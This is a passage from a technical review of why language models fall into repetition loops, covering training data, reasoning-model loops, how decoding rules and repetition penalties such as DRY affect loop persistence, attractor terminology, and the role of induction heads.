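Hiding repeated sequences almost eliminated repetition on two of the three datasets, while random hiding was far less effective. Hiding repeated sequences also made the models worse at predicting real text. On Wikipedia, perplexity rose from 22.0 to 28.3, compared with 23.5 for random hiding. Earlier occurrences apparently help a model predict what comes next, especially words tied to a text's theme. An ordinary model gave these words noticeably lower probabilities when their earlier occurrences were hidden. A page about generals will mention generals again, and a model that has learned this pattern may reuse words as a result.

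The experiment is strong evidence that models learn to repeat, but it does not separate the effect of the training text from that of the model's internal mechanisms. Repetition dropout leaves the repeats in the text but makes it harder for the model to learn to copy them, so we would expect the same result if copying circuits caused the repetition.

Li and colleagues regard self-reinforcement as another consequence of learning from repetitive text. In their examples, models trained with repetition dropout sometimes reused a phrase but did not fall into endless loops.

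Training data also seems to matter in larger models. In the OPT family, repetition fell sharply as size increased to 6.7 billion parameters, but further increases helped less, and the 66-billion-parameter model still repeated itself a lot. Fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on Alpaca, an instruction dataset with little repetition, reduced the Rep-2 score of its output from 47.8% to 15.1%. Fine-tuning it instead on a more repetitive instruction dataset made from Wikipedia text raised the score to 54.1%. Instruction tuning therefore does not by itself reduce repetition, although the two datasets also differ in ways other than repetitiveness.

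Training data and model size do not fully determine whether a model gets stuck repeating, at least when it is given only two tokens. Vera Zúñiga compared Pythia and GPT-Neo, two model families trained on a text collection called the Pile. In the versions with about one billion parameters, both most often arrived at a line break. Pythia then predicted another line break, and so on forever, whereas GPT-Neo always moved on to something else. The families also differ in their tokenizers and training settings, so the comparison does not show why.

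If the training-data account is right, a steered model trained on less repetitive text should loop less. One could test this by over-steering a model trained with repetition dropout. The model should produce varied nonsense instead of loops, unless the steering vector can cause a loop without a learned tendency to repeat.

### Repeating when there is nothing left to say

Some researchers think models repeat themselves when they do not know how to continue. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) created this situation by asking models for more facts than exist. One prompt began a list of "25 colors" in the Olympic rings, which have five. The researchers classified each item as correct, invented or a repetition of an earlier one.

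Small models in the Pythia family mostly repeated earlier items, while larger ones invented new items. When asked about made-up people, for whom no correct answer exists, models with fewer than a billion parameters invented about 15% of their answers, and larger ones invented over 30%. Longer training also shifted models from repetition to invention, as did instruction tuning in most cases.

The same order appeared within a single answer, where models usually gave correct items first, then invented ones, and finally repeated themselves. The scoring partly explains this, because an item can only count as a repetition after it has appeared once. But Gemma 4's list of constellations, which ended in a long run of "Volans", also fits the pattern. Raising the temperature reduced repetition, but the model invented more facts and gave fewer correct ones.

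Ivgi and colleagues suggest that a model falls back on earlier text because that text is already known to be plausible in the context. They assume that the model is uncertain when the question has no more answers, but do not measure this. They also note that the uncertainty may not be visible in the logits, since switching to repetition can make the repeated tokens look very probable. High entropy before a loop would support their explanation, but low entropy would not refute it, so the explanation is difficult to test from the outputs alone.

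The fallback account predicts that a strong steering vector will make the model uncertain how to continue, so it will first invent facts and then repeat itself. It also predicts that small models will start repeating at lower strengths than large ones. Braun and colleagues observed invention before repetition as the strength increased, and larger models tolerated stronger steering. But the invented facts suited the direction of steering, so the vector may have produced them directly. A model steered towards negative sentiment may still have the knowledge it needs to describe an article correctly.

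### Loops in reasoning models

In reasoning models, loops often begin when the model cannot find the next step towards a solution. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* tested several of these models on problems from AIME, a high-school mathematics competition. A response counted as looping if the same run of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. With greedy decoding, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 looped in 76% of its responses, and the 32-billion-parameter version in 37%.

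Student models looped more than the teacher models whose output they were trained on. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of responses, while its teacher, QwQ-32B, looped in 4%. A perfect copy would have looped no more than the teacher, so the researchers conclude that errors in learning are a key cause of looping. In one case, they gave QwQ-32B the student's reasoning up to the start of its final loop. QwQ-32B continued from there and made progress, so the earlier text had not made the loop unavoidable.

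The study describes two ways such errors can cause loops. In the first, the model avoids a step that is hard to learn. Suppose the teacher takes the correct next step with probability 0.7 and starts again with probability 0.3. The student has learned how to start again but cannot tell the correct step from four similar ones, so it divides the 0.7 equally among the five, giving each 0.14. Starting again now has the highest probability, so greedy decoding chooses it every time.

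To test this, the researchers trained a small transformer to navigate a graph with five paths leading from a hub, only one of which reached the goal. With greedy decoding, the model often went back and forth between the start and the hub. It reached the goal in 5.5% of cases, compared with the 20% expected from choosing a path at random.

Small errors can also cause loops if the model keeps making the same ones. In another version of the task, the training examples chose all five paths equally often, so no choice was especially hard to learn. The model still slightly preferred some paths, usually the same ones each time it returned to the hub. Greedy decoding turned this preference into a loop, and the model reached the goal only 44% of the time, compared with about 99% with sampling. The second-ranked path also tended to stay the same between visits, even though greedy decoding never took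 it, so the preference didn't come only from the model seeing its own earlier choices.

Sampling at a higher temperature reduces looping in both cases but corrects neither error, so the researchers call it a stopgap. When the errors were small, the model's walks at temperature 1 were about as long as the teacher's. When the correct path was hard to learn, its walks averaged 67 tokens, compared with 25 for a perfect learner, even after the researchers had added some exploration to the training examples.

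Self-reinforcement makes these loops harder to leave. In the graph task, it appeared when one in a thousand training examples was an endless loop. The probability of starting the loop again then rose towards 1 as the model repeated it. Without those examples, the probability stayed about the same. This supports Li and colleagues' view that models learn self-reinforcement from their training data, and suggests that a very small amount of looping text may be enough.

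If steering causes loops through similar errors, sampling should break the loops when the vector changes the probabilities only a little. The Eiffel Tower loops occurred at temperature 1, so on this view the vector must have changed the probabilities a lot.

Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, found that reasoning models often repeat their reasoning before they repeat their wording. They tested models on 700 problems, from calculating long decimal expansions to solving logical paradoxes, and distinguished loops of digits from loops of statements. Digit loops were common in all types of model. Qwen3-8B produced them on 19% of the problems and its base version on 21%. Qwen3-8B produced statement loops on 10% of the problems and its base version on under 2%, so training a model to reason seems to make statement loops more likely.

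Duan and colleagues report no significant link between looping and model size, which appears to contradict the AIME results. In their data, however, the share of problems with a loop fell from 62% at 7 billion parameters to 50% at 32 billion among the Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. In the Qwen3 family, it stayed close to 30% at every size. Larger models may loop less in some families but not in others.

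To see how statement loops begin, the researchers grouped sentences by the model's internal activations. Before the model repeated text word for word, it was already cycling through the same groups in different wording. Many of these sentences began with "But" or "Wait", as the model kept returning to a problem it could not solve. A detector based on the activations caught 64% to 76% of the loops, on average more than 1,300 tokens before verbatim repetition began, but it also gave false alarms on 24% to 34% of responses without a loop. Once exact repetition started, entropy dropped sharply.

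A steered model that gets stuck in this way should also restate the same idea in different words before it repeats itself exactly. If it goes straight from a fluent sentence to "E E E E E", a reasoning impasse probably isn't the cause.

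## Low-entropy states and why loops are hard to leave

The cause of a loop may differ from what sustains it. A model might rarely enter loops but never leave them, or enter them often and leave after two or three repetitions. *FOCUS & RePAIR* therefore separates the risk of entering a loop from the loop's persistence, which is how likely the model is to stay in it.

### Entering a loop and staying in it

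The study is mainly about pruning, which shrinks a model by removing parts of its network. It compared a Llama model with two pruned versions, and all three continued Wikipedia passages for 200 tokens. With top-p sampling at 0.9, repetition dominated 5.9% of the original model's texts, and 12.4% and 15.4% of the pruned models' texts. With greedy decoding, the shares were 26.6%, 63.1% and 63.7%.

The researchers then tested how easily the unpruned model could avoid its loops. They generated 1,000 texts, found where the first loop began in each repetitive one, and replaced two tokens there with alternatives from the model's top two candidates. The model then regenerated the rest of the text.

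| | Repetitive texts before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Top-p sampling | 5.9% | 0.7% |
| Greedy decoding | 26.6% | 10.8% |

Changing two tokens prevented about three in five of the greedy loops. Greedy decoding is deterministic, so all of these loops would have returned without the change. The drop under sampling is larger but harder to interpret, because resampling from the same point would have removed some of those loops even without the change.

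The study also derives an upper bound on the probability that a text becomes repetitive:

P(repetitive) ≤ R × ρ^ℓ

R is the probability of entering a loop. ρ is the highest probability, at any point in the loop, of staying in it for one more token, and ℓ is the number of consecutive loop tokens that make a text count as repetitive. Halving R halves the bound, but if ℓ is 60, lowering ρ from 0.99 to 0.95 cuts ρ^ℓ from 0.55 to 0.05, so a small change in ρ can matter more than a large change in R.

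A model can be uncertain when it enters a loop. Duan and colleagues found that just before reasoning models began repeating statements, they used words that typically appear where the model is uncertain most often and gave them the most attention. Entropy fell only once exact repetition had started, so low entropy is more a feature of staying in these loops than of entering them.

### The chance of one more copy

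Chen and Wang start from a loop that is already running and ask what could end it. As long as the loop continues, its text is known in advance. One can therefore paste many copies into the context, run the model once, and read off the probability q of the loop's next token at every position. Multiplying these probabilities over one copy gives Q_n, the chance of completing another copy after n copies. The chance that a loop with k copies survives at least m more is then

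Q_k × Q_(k+1) × ... × Q_(k+m−1)

The formula holds for any decoding rule, as long as q is the probability after the rule truncates and rescales the distribution. In a simulation, 78.9% of sampled loops survived, compared with a calculated 78.6%.

Suppose a loop is five tokens long and q is 0.98 at every step. Ten more copies require 50 more loop tokens, so under pure sampling, which draws from all tokens, the probability of ten more copies is 0.98^50, or about 0.36. On average, the loop produces about nine more copies before it ends. Under top-p sampling at 0.9, the loop's next token reaches the threshold by itself, so the software discards every alternative and the loop is certain to continue.

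A single position where the loop token is less probable can change this. The second loop in the table has a q of 0.99 at four positions and 0.85 at the fifth, where the next most likely token has a probability of 0.06. Top-p sampling keeps both tokens at that position and rescales the loop token's probability to 0.85 / 0.91, or about 0.93.

| Five-token loop | Ten more copies, pure sampling | Ten more copies, top-p 0.9 |
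|---|---|---|
| q = 0.98 at all five positions | 0.36 | 1 |
| q = 0.99 at four positions, 0.85 at one | 0.13 | 0.51 |

These examples keep q constant, but self-reinforcement raises it with each copy, so the chance of escape shrinks. Under pure sampling, a loop can last forever only if the escape probabilities of all future copies add up to a finite number. For example, the loop is certain to end eventually if the chance of escape after n copies is 1/n, but it may never end if that chance is 1/n².

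### When the decoding rule removes the exit

Top-p sampling has a threshold π, such as 0.9. Chen and Wang prove that, for any π above one half, a position is locked exactly when q ≥ π. If q < π, top-p sampling keeps at least one more token, so the model can leave the loop. A loop is certain to continue forever if all its positions are locked and stay locked.

Greedy decoding locks a position much more easily, since a q of 0.3 is enough if every other token is below 0.3. Pure sampling never locks a position, because softmax gives every token a nonzero probability.

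*Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* (2020), an earlier theoretical paper on endless text in general, shows that a model certain to finish its text under pure sampling can still run on forever when the decoding rule drops some tokens. Whether a text ends therefore depends on the decoding rule as well as the model's probabilities.

Lowering the temperature makes loops harder to leave, but it affects which positions lock only if the software applies it before truncation. In that case, a lower temperature raises q before the comparison with π. At a temperature of 0.7 and a π of 0.9, any position where the model's original q is at least 0.823 is locked. Even without truncation, a low temperature lengthens loops. At 0.6, the q of 0.98 in the example above rises to at least 0.998, and the chance of ten more copies rises from 0.36 to at least 0.92.

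Chen and Wang measured locking in eleven instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They pasted English and Chinese sentences from Wikipedia, and hand-written items such as lines of dialogue, up to 200 times each. Under top-p 0.9, between 71% and 100% of the repeated passages, depending on the model, were locked at every position through the last ten repetitions, compared with none under pure sampling.

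Most tokens become predictable quickly. The median token in a sentence was above the 0.9 threshold from the first repetition. But a sentence has no exit from the loop only when its least predictable token also passes the threshold. Half of the sentences had reached that point after 5 to 71 repetitions, depending on the model.

A loop can also run to the length limit without a lock. Chen and Wang had two models write structured output, such as tables, JSON records and lists, with a limit of 3,000 tokens. The table shows how many of 360 outputs ended in a loop that ran to the limit.

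| Sampling | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' settings (temperature 0.6, with truncation) | 59 | 54 |
| Temperature 0.6, no truncation | 53 | 40 |
| Temperature 1, no truncation | 24 | 0 |

Removing truncation made locks impossible but eliminated only six of the 59 endless loops in the Qwen model. Raising the temperature helped more, though perhaps partly by preventing loops from starting. After 200 repetitions, even at temperature 1, the median chance of leaving the loop during the next copy was only 0.016% in Qwen3-8B, or about one in 6,300, compared with about 10% in Llama-3.2-3B. At the Qwen3-8B rate, a 25-token loop has a 98% chance of filling another 3,000 tokens.

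Locking is therefore the extreme case of a model being so certain of the next token that it is unlikely to leave the loop before the text ends. The Eiffel Tower experiment shows how certain a steered model can be. Without truncation, a single-token loop like "E E E E E" needs a q of about 0.9965 at every step to have an even chance of lasting 200 tokens.

Chen and Wang measured only unsteered models, but their method would also work on steered ones. A fixed steering vector adds no randomness, so the probabilities along a loop are still fully determined. Running the same repeated text with and without the vector would show how much the loop's persistence depends on the vector.

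### Penalties with and without a ceiling

Many programs try to prevent loops by subtracting a penalty from the logits of tokens that have already appeared. Chen and Wang divide these penalties into those with a fixed maximum and those that keep growing as the loop continues.

A capped penalty only raises the threshold for locking. With π at 0.9, penalties of 1, 2 and 3 on the loop's next token raise the q that guarantees a lock to 0.961, 0.985 and 0.9945. A token with a q of 0.98 therefore stays locked under a penalty of 1, but a penalty of 2 may free it. Since self-reinforcement keeps increasing q, it can eventually exceed the threshold set by any fixed penalty of moderate size.

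The presence penalty is limited because it subtracts the same amount from a token's logit however often the token has appeared. The frequency penalty subtracts more with each appearance, so it should eventually outweigh any logit advantage the repeated tokens have. But llama.cpp counts only the last 64 tokens by default, which limits this penalty too.

Penalties also lower the logits of alternatives that have already appeared in the text, so they help little if every likely way out of the loop uses such words. Escape is therefore guaranteed only through tokens that are not yet in the text, and the penalty has to grow larger than the model's preference for the loop's next token over all unused tokens combined.

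| Decoding rule | Passages still locked in the last ten repetitions, range over eleven models |
|---|---|
| Pure sampling | 0% |
| Top-p 0.9 | 71–100% |
| Temperature 0.7, then top-p 0.9 | 89–100% |
| Top-p 0.9 with a presence penalty of 1 | 19–100% |
| Top-p 0.9 with a frequency penalty of 0.5 over 64 tokens | 15–99% |
| Top-p 0.9 with a frequency penalty over the whole text | 0% |
| Top-p 0.9 with DRY | 0–2% |

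The low ends of the two ranges for capped penalties both come from Gemma-2-2B. In the other ten models, the presence penalty left at least 77% of passages locked, and the short-window frequency penalty left at least 56% locked.

DRY, short for "Don't Repeat Yourself", penalizes the continuation of a repeated sequence instead of individual tokens. It finds the longest earlier passage that matches the end of the current text, then penalizes the token that followed it. For a match of M ≥ 2 tokens, the default penalty is 0.8 × 1.75^(M−2). The penalty is 1.4 for a match of three tokens and about 70 for a match of ten, which is enough to end almost any loop.

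*Don't Repeat Yourself* (Weidmann, Roush and colleagues, 2026) tested DRY on three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. A new token extended a copy of at least four earlier tokens at 12.4% of steps without any penalty and at 6.5% with DRY. In a control that disturbed the logits equally often but without regard to matching text, the rate was 12.1%. This suggests that random disturbance is not enough and that the change has to lower the probability of the token that would continue the loop.

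DRY is less effective against loops of short lines, however. To avoid disrupting formatting, it does not let a match extend across a line break, colon, quotation mark or asterisk, and it never penalizes these characters themselves. Every match in such a loop is therefore short, and the penalty stays small. Chen and Wang tested this by inserting a colon at regular intervals into repeated sentences. With a colon after every six tokens, 61% of the loops that were locked under top-p sampling stayed locked under DRY. With a colon after every eight, only 0.2% did. When they inserted semicolons, which do not interrupt a match, none stayed locked.

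The same pattern appeared when six models wrote freely. In all 199 loops that occurred despite DRY, the longest stretch without one of the special characters was seven tokens or fewer. In steered models, DRY should therefore act strongly on "initials initials initials" but not at all on an endless run of line breaks, which *EnSToM* reported at its highest steering strength.

Chen and Wang close the gap by also counting how often the same continuation has occurred. Their extra penalty triples with each further copy, whatever characters the loop contains. In 1,800 structured outputs from five models, DRY alone left 150 loops that ran to the length limit, and adding the extra penalty left none. In 34 outputs a loop still appeared but then ended, so the penalty mainly kept loops from continuing.

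Suppressing copies with DRY also lowered accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks, by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points in two models, because derivations constantly reuse earlier expressions. Replacing DRY's length-based penalty with the count-based one restored the original accuracy. Weidmann and colleagues found no loss on the easier benchmark with a 70-billion-parameter model, so the effect may depend on the model and the difficulty of the problems.

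### What "attractor" means for a language model

Researchers often call a repetition loop an attractor. In dynamical systems, an attractor is a state or cycle that a system approaches from a whole region of starting points, called its basin of attraction, and then does not leave. A locked loop meets the second condition but does not necessarily meet the first. If a model could reach the loop from only one unusual phrase, the loop would have almost no basin.

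*On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics* (2026), a theoretical paper on transformers, proves that greedy decoding must eventually cycle if the model sees only a limited number of recent tokens. As with the Markov chain in the previous section, the model must return to an earlier state because the number of possible contexts is finite. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of 1,000, that number has about 4,700 digits. The model could write varied text for longer than anyone could run it and still be consistent with the proof, so the proof does not explain why real loops start after a few hundred tokens and have short periods.

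Until the window is full, the model never returns to an earlier state, even though the text repeats, because each copy lengthens the context. The growing number of copies raises q, so the loop gets harder to leave with each repetition.

Some studies use the word strictly. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) feeds continuous values back into a model instead of discrete tokens, so cycles and the boundaries between their basins can be computed. In one case, the researchers started the system at 17 temperatures on each side of such a boundary. It always settled into one cycle when started below the boundary and another when started above it.

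Other papers use "attractor" more loosely. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026), models repeatedly rephrase a sentence. With greedy decoding, they soon return the same sentence every time or alternate between a few versions, and the paper calls these outcomes attractors. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) explicitly uses the term as an analogy for the regions where conversations between copies of a model tend to end up. Neither case requires the model to repeat tokens within a single text. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) warns that claims about basins are more fragile for language models than for systems with directly specified dynamics, because each step passes through text and random sampling.

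In *FOCUS & RePAIR*, about two in five of the greedy texts that had looped became repetitive again after a two-token replacement. This is indirect evidence that some ordinary loops may have basins wide enough to include a slightly altered text, though the model may instead have fallen into a different loop.

### A census of self-repeating tokens

Vera Zúñiga's census of 17 models, which the previous section introduced, tests both conditions, arrival and staying, in a setting where each token depends only on the last two:

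x_(t+1) = argmax p(x | x_(t−1), x_t)

A token is a fixed point if the model, after seeing it twice, predicts it again and so repeats it forever. The fixed-point fraction, φ, is the share of starting pairs that end in such a token. In eight of the 17 models, φ was at least 0.3 and at least 30% of the pairs ended at the same token, a pattern that Vera Zúñiga calls a funnel.

The most useful result is that φ splits into two factors:

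φ ≈ (share of starts that arrive at the most common end point) × (whether that token continues itself)

Across model sizes, the second factor is close to 1 in the Pythia family and close to 0 in the GPT-Neo family.

| Model | Share arriving at the most common end point | φ |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 0.46 | 0.05 |
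| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 0.59 | 0.04 |

GPT-Neo 2.7B switches to the line break from other tokens more often than Pythia 1B does, but it almost never repeats it. A model's tendency to produce a token is thus separate from its tendency to keep repeating it.

A steering vector that makes a word very likely will make the model write that word often, but this alone does not show that the model will write it again right after itself. In *Where a Model Sends Its Own Repeated Token* (2026), Vera Zúñiga tested 3,471 common words and characters in unsteered Pythia 410M and found that only 8 continued themselves. If that model were steered into repeating an arbitrary word, either the vector would have to keep favoring the word, or the text would probably need more than two copies of it before copying alone could sustain the loop.

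Vera Zúñiga stresses that the census has a narrow scope. φ shrinks as the window widens, and it can change completely when other text comes before the starting pair. *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026), by the same author, put the same nine-token fragment of a table of contents before every starting pair. φ rose almost to 1 in two models and fell almost to 0 in four.

| Model | φ without the fragment | φ with the fragment |
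|---|---|---|
| Falcon3-1B | 0.21 | 0.98 |
| Minerva-3B | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Pythia 410M (deduplicated training text) | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| SmolLM-1.7B | 0.56 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 0.57 | 0.01 |

The model alone does not determine the direction either, because a different nine-token fragment raised φ to 0.98 in Qwen1.5-1.8B. Vera Zúñiga tried to predict the direction from the fragment's length, its content and the type of model, but each attempt failed on a wider sample. φ is therefore not a general measure of how prone a model is to looping, and its relation to repetition in ordinary generated text is unknown.

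An apparent attractor can come from the way researchers run the model. *What Iterated Self-Feeding Probes of Language Models Measure* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model repeatedly replaces each token in a ring based on its neighbors. At low temperature, line breaks filled 74% of the ring in Pythia 410M, and the change looked like a sharp phase transition. Adding one special token that marks the beginning of a text reduced the share to 24%, and models designed to fill in missing words showed no transition. These results undermined Vera Zúñiga's initial view that the transition was a property of language models.

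### Loops as a loss of dimension

Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2025), in *Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models*, describe degeneration as a collapse onto a simpler attractor and measure how varied a model's predictions are. At each position in a text, they record the logarithms of the model's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. This gives one long vector per position. They then count what share of all pairs of vectors, S(ε), lie within a distance ε of each other. The correlation dimension d describes how this share grows at small distances:

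S(ε) ∝ ε^d

For points spread evenly along a line, doubling ε doubles the share of pairs within distance ε of each other, so d is 1. On a flat surface, doubling ε quadruples that share, so d is 2. A model reading a loop keeps making nearly the same few predictions, so its vectors cluster at a few points and the dimension is low. Articles from a philosophy encyclopedia had an average dimension of 6.27, while obviously repetitive patterns averaged 1.83.

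However, a low dimension is not enough to identify a loop. Du and Tanaka-Ishii had GPT-4o write normal answers to 20 questions, along with deliberately repetitive, incoherent and bland ones. They then used another model to measure the dimension of the answers.

| Answers | Correlation dimension | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5.04 | 10.79 |
| Repetitive | 3.80 | 1.25 |
| Incoherent | 3.96 | 13.24 |
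| Bland | 4.51 | 4.24 |

Repetitive and incoherent answers have nearly the same dimension, but their perplexities are at opposite extremes. Dimension could therefore be used to detect that over-steered text has degenerated, but perplexity would better distinguish a loop from varied nonsense.

The measure also cannot show that a loop is an attractor, because it describes the geometry of one text, while a basin of attraction concerns what happens from many starting points. The repetitive answers were deliberately generated with GPT-4o, so they are not examples of a model getting stuck. Du and Tanaka-Ishii say that such collapses are generally irreversible, but they say this as part of their comparison with chaotic systems, and these measurements do not test it.

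### Low entropy as a description

In a loop, the model usually gives the token that continues the loop a probability close to 1, which both lowers the entropy and keeps the loop going. Explaining the loop's persistence by its low entropy is therefore nearly circular, and it doesn't show whether the high probability comes from copying, a steering vector or something else.

Whether a position is locked depends on how much probability the decoding rule leaves for tokens that exit the loop, not on the entropy. Suppose the loop's next token has a probability of 0.92, and 1,000 other tokens share the rest equally. Those tokens raise the entropy to about 1.2 bits, but top-p sampling at 0.9 discards them all, so the position is locked. If the loop's next token instead has a probability of 0.85 and one other token has the remaining 0.15, the entropy is only about 0.6 bits, but the position is open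 because top-p sampling keeps both tokens.

Low entropy is also common in good text, so it does not identify a loop by itself. A model assigns nearly all the probability to one next token when it completes a familiar name, recites a poem or closes a bracket in code. *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (2026) used artificial token streams to test a monitor that compares the probability of each chosen token with the value expected from the model's entropy. The monitor detected only 42% of confident loops and raised false alarms on 63% of healthy streams. In a confident loop, the model gives a token high probability and then chooses it, so the monitor has no mismatch to detect.

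The timing of the drop in entropy could be more informative than its size. If self-reinforcement sustains a steered loop, entropy should fall over several repetitions. If the vector is strong enough to determine the next token by itself, entropy should already be low before any text has repeated. Average entropy over the whole text would be similar in both cases.

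## Attention heads that copy earlier text

Induction heads are the leading candidates for the mechanism behind self-reinforcement, the rise in a phrase's probability as it repeats. These attention heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of the token that followed it. They work on any sequence, which fits Xu and colleagues' finding that even random strings become more probable with each copy.

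### How the circuit continues A B C A B

At each position in a text, an attention head computes a score for every position up to and including the current one. Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one. The head then uses these weights to average information from those positions and adds the result to the residual stream.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) describes how two attention heads in different layers can work together to copy earlier text. For example, if the text so far is A B C A B, the two heads can make C more likely to come next.

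1. In a lower layer, a previous-token head adds information about each token to the position after it. The third position, which holds C, now also contains the information that B came before it.
2. In a higher layer, the induction head at the final B gives high scores to positions that follow an earlier B. The third position matches, so it receives much of the head's attention.
3. The induction head copies the token it finds there, which raises the logit of C.

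If the decoding rule picks C, the text becomes A B C A B C. The current token is now C, and an A followed the earlier C, so the head raises the logit of A. It then does the same for B, and then for C again. The circuit can therefore sustain a phrase loop, which a constant steering vector cannot easily do by itself.

Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by two behaviors on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence (prefix matching) and raise the logit of that attended token (copying). *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) measures prefix matching by giving a model 1,000 common tokens twice. A head's induction score is the average attention from each token in the second copy to the token that followed its first occurrence. The score doesn't measure the head's output, so a head with a high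 score may not copy.

An accidental repetition gives the circuit more positions to match. Suppose 200 unrelated tokens come before several copies of a five-token phrase, and a matching position gets 50 times as much attention weight as any other. Each copy adds one matching position and four others.

| Earlier copies of the phrase | Share of the head's attention on matching positions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
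| 2 | 32% |
| 5 | 53% |
| 10 | 68% |
| 50 | 86% |

The share rises quickly and then levels off, much like the probabilities that Xu and colleagues measured. In ordinary text, "the" may have come before ten different nouns, so a head that attends to all ten matches spreads its support over ten tokens. The matches in a loop are all followed by the same token, so the head's support goes to that token alone.

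A copying head can continue a run of one repeated token only after the token has appeared at least twice. In "initials initials", the second word follows an earlier "initials", so the head can attend to the second word while processing it and predict a third. But two copies may not be enough for copying to outweigh the rest of the model.

### Copying and the training data

Repetitive training text may cause loops through its effect on induction heads, which would also explain why repetition dropout worked for Li and colleagues. Vera Zúñiga cites one study in which repeated training data damaged these heads, and another in which the frequency of repeated word pairs determined whether the heads formed. But researchers have not tested the training-data and copying explanations against each other across a broad set of independently trained models.

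In Vera Zúñiga's census, about 1% of starting pairs ended in a self-repeating token in an RWKV and a Mamba model of roughly 400 million parameters, compared with 46% in Pythia 410M. All three were trained on the same text collection, but RWKV and Mamba carry a running summary of the text forward instead of using attention heads. Attention seems a likely explanation for the difference, but having attention heads is not enough to make a model repeat a token, since the GPT-Neo models also have them and rarely got stuck. The census also uses a two-token window, which leaves induction heads little to copy.

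### Removing induction heads from ordinary loops

A more direct test is to switch the heads off. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (Doan, Hiraoka and Inui, 2025) took 100 greedily decoded texts that contained loops and disabled attention heads at the point where the repetition began. The paper worked mainly with Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 heads.

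Doan and colleagues sharply reduced repetition by disabling the 3% of heads with the strongest prefix matching. This is good evidence that induction heads help cause ordinary loops. However, disabling random heads also reduced repetition somewhat, and disabling more than 3% of the induction heads brought some of it back. They conclude that only a small set of heads is responsible. Repetition may also have returned because disabling many heads damaged the model enough to cause new loops, which would fit the broken outputs they saw in a related test.

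In that test, the model had to learn from ten examples how to tell whether a short letter sequence followed a pattern, such as X H X H. Without the top 3% of induction heads, the share of patterned sequences that it recognized fell by 75 to 77 percentage points. Removing these heads to prevent loops therefore also damages the model's ability to learn from examples in a prompt. Doan and colleagues suspect that induction heads detect the repetition and then activate MLP neurons that produce further copies.

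### The toxicity theory

Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models* that loops occur because induction heads dominate the output and suppress the contributions of other heads. They call this effect toxicity.

The researchers asked five instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters to repeat a token a given number of times, from 2 to 512. For requests above 8, they started the reply with eight copies already written. The models usually wrote too many copies, and beyond some requested number the replies suddenly became far longer. The models tended to keep repeating common tokens for too long, but often stopped too early with rare ones.

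Wang and colleagues argue that poor counting cannot explain this, because the models mostly overshot. But a model that has lost count may also continue the run and overshoot, so the results do not show whether the models failed to count or failed to stop.

To find the induction heads, they used activation patching, which inserts part of a model's activity on one text into its run on another. The "clean" text consists of random tokens that include a pair, P Q, and ends with another P, so copying predicts Q. The "corrupted" text has a random token in place of Q. The researchers ran the model on the corrupted text again, this time with one head's output taken from the clean run. The head's importance is the share of Q's lost logit that this restores:

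I = (patched logit − corrupted logit) / (clean logit − corrupted logit)

If Q has a logit of 10 in the clean run, 2 in the corrupted run and 4 after patching, the head's importance is 0.25. Wang and colleagues treated the top 2% of heads as induction heads and defined the toxicity ratio as

τ = (sum of |I| over induction heads) / (sum of |I| over all heads)

They call a generation step toxic if τ is at least 0.65, a threshold they chose for their experiments. τ rose sharply when they asked Qwen2.5-7B for 512 copies, but stayed relatively low on benchmark questions. Entropy also fell much faster in toxic conditions.

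| | Initial entropy | Rate of decline |
|---|---|---|
| τ below 0.5 | 5.2 | 0.3 |
| τ of at least 0.65 | 4.8 | 1.7 |

These measurements fit the theory but do not establish it. The researchers selected the induction heads for their influence on copying, so these heads should be expected to have a large share of the influence while the model copies. A high τ does not show suppression, because this share can also rise when the induction heads contribute more, even if no other head contributes less.

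The theory's two main lemmas are also weak. Under the first, once τ passes the threshold, its expected value at the next step is at least as high as its current value. In the informal proof, dominant induction heads favor the existing pattern, which lowers entropy and makes copying an even better strategy. The proof describes self-reinforcement but does not derive it from how the model works.

According to the second lemma, entropy falls by at least k × τ × log|V| per toxic step, where |V| is the vocabulary size and k is a constant, which the proof sets to 1 for a single-token loop. The proof assumes that entropy one step earlier was log|V|, the maximum, which would require every token to be equally likely. For a single-token loop in Qwen, with a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens and a τ of 0.65, entropy would have to fall by at least 7.7 in one step, using natural logarithms. Entropy cannot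 be negative, so it could not have fallen that far from its measured starting value of 4.8.

The proposed remedy provides better evidence. It divides the output of each induction head by log(t + 2), where t counts the generation steps, so after 500 tokens the output is about a sixth of its normal size. When asked for 512 copies, the modified Qwen model stopped after about 119. When the heads' output was permanently halved instead, the model continued to the length limit. Perplexity on ordinary writing tasks rose only from 2.21 to 2.25.

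Weakening the heads ended a run that otherwise continued to the limit, which suggests that the heads help sustain it. But the paper's claim that the modified model follows requested counts accurately up to 512 does not fit a result of 119. The experiment also lacks a control in which randomly chosen heads are weakened, and Doan and colleagues' results show why that control matters.

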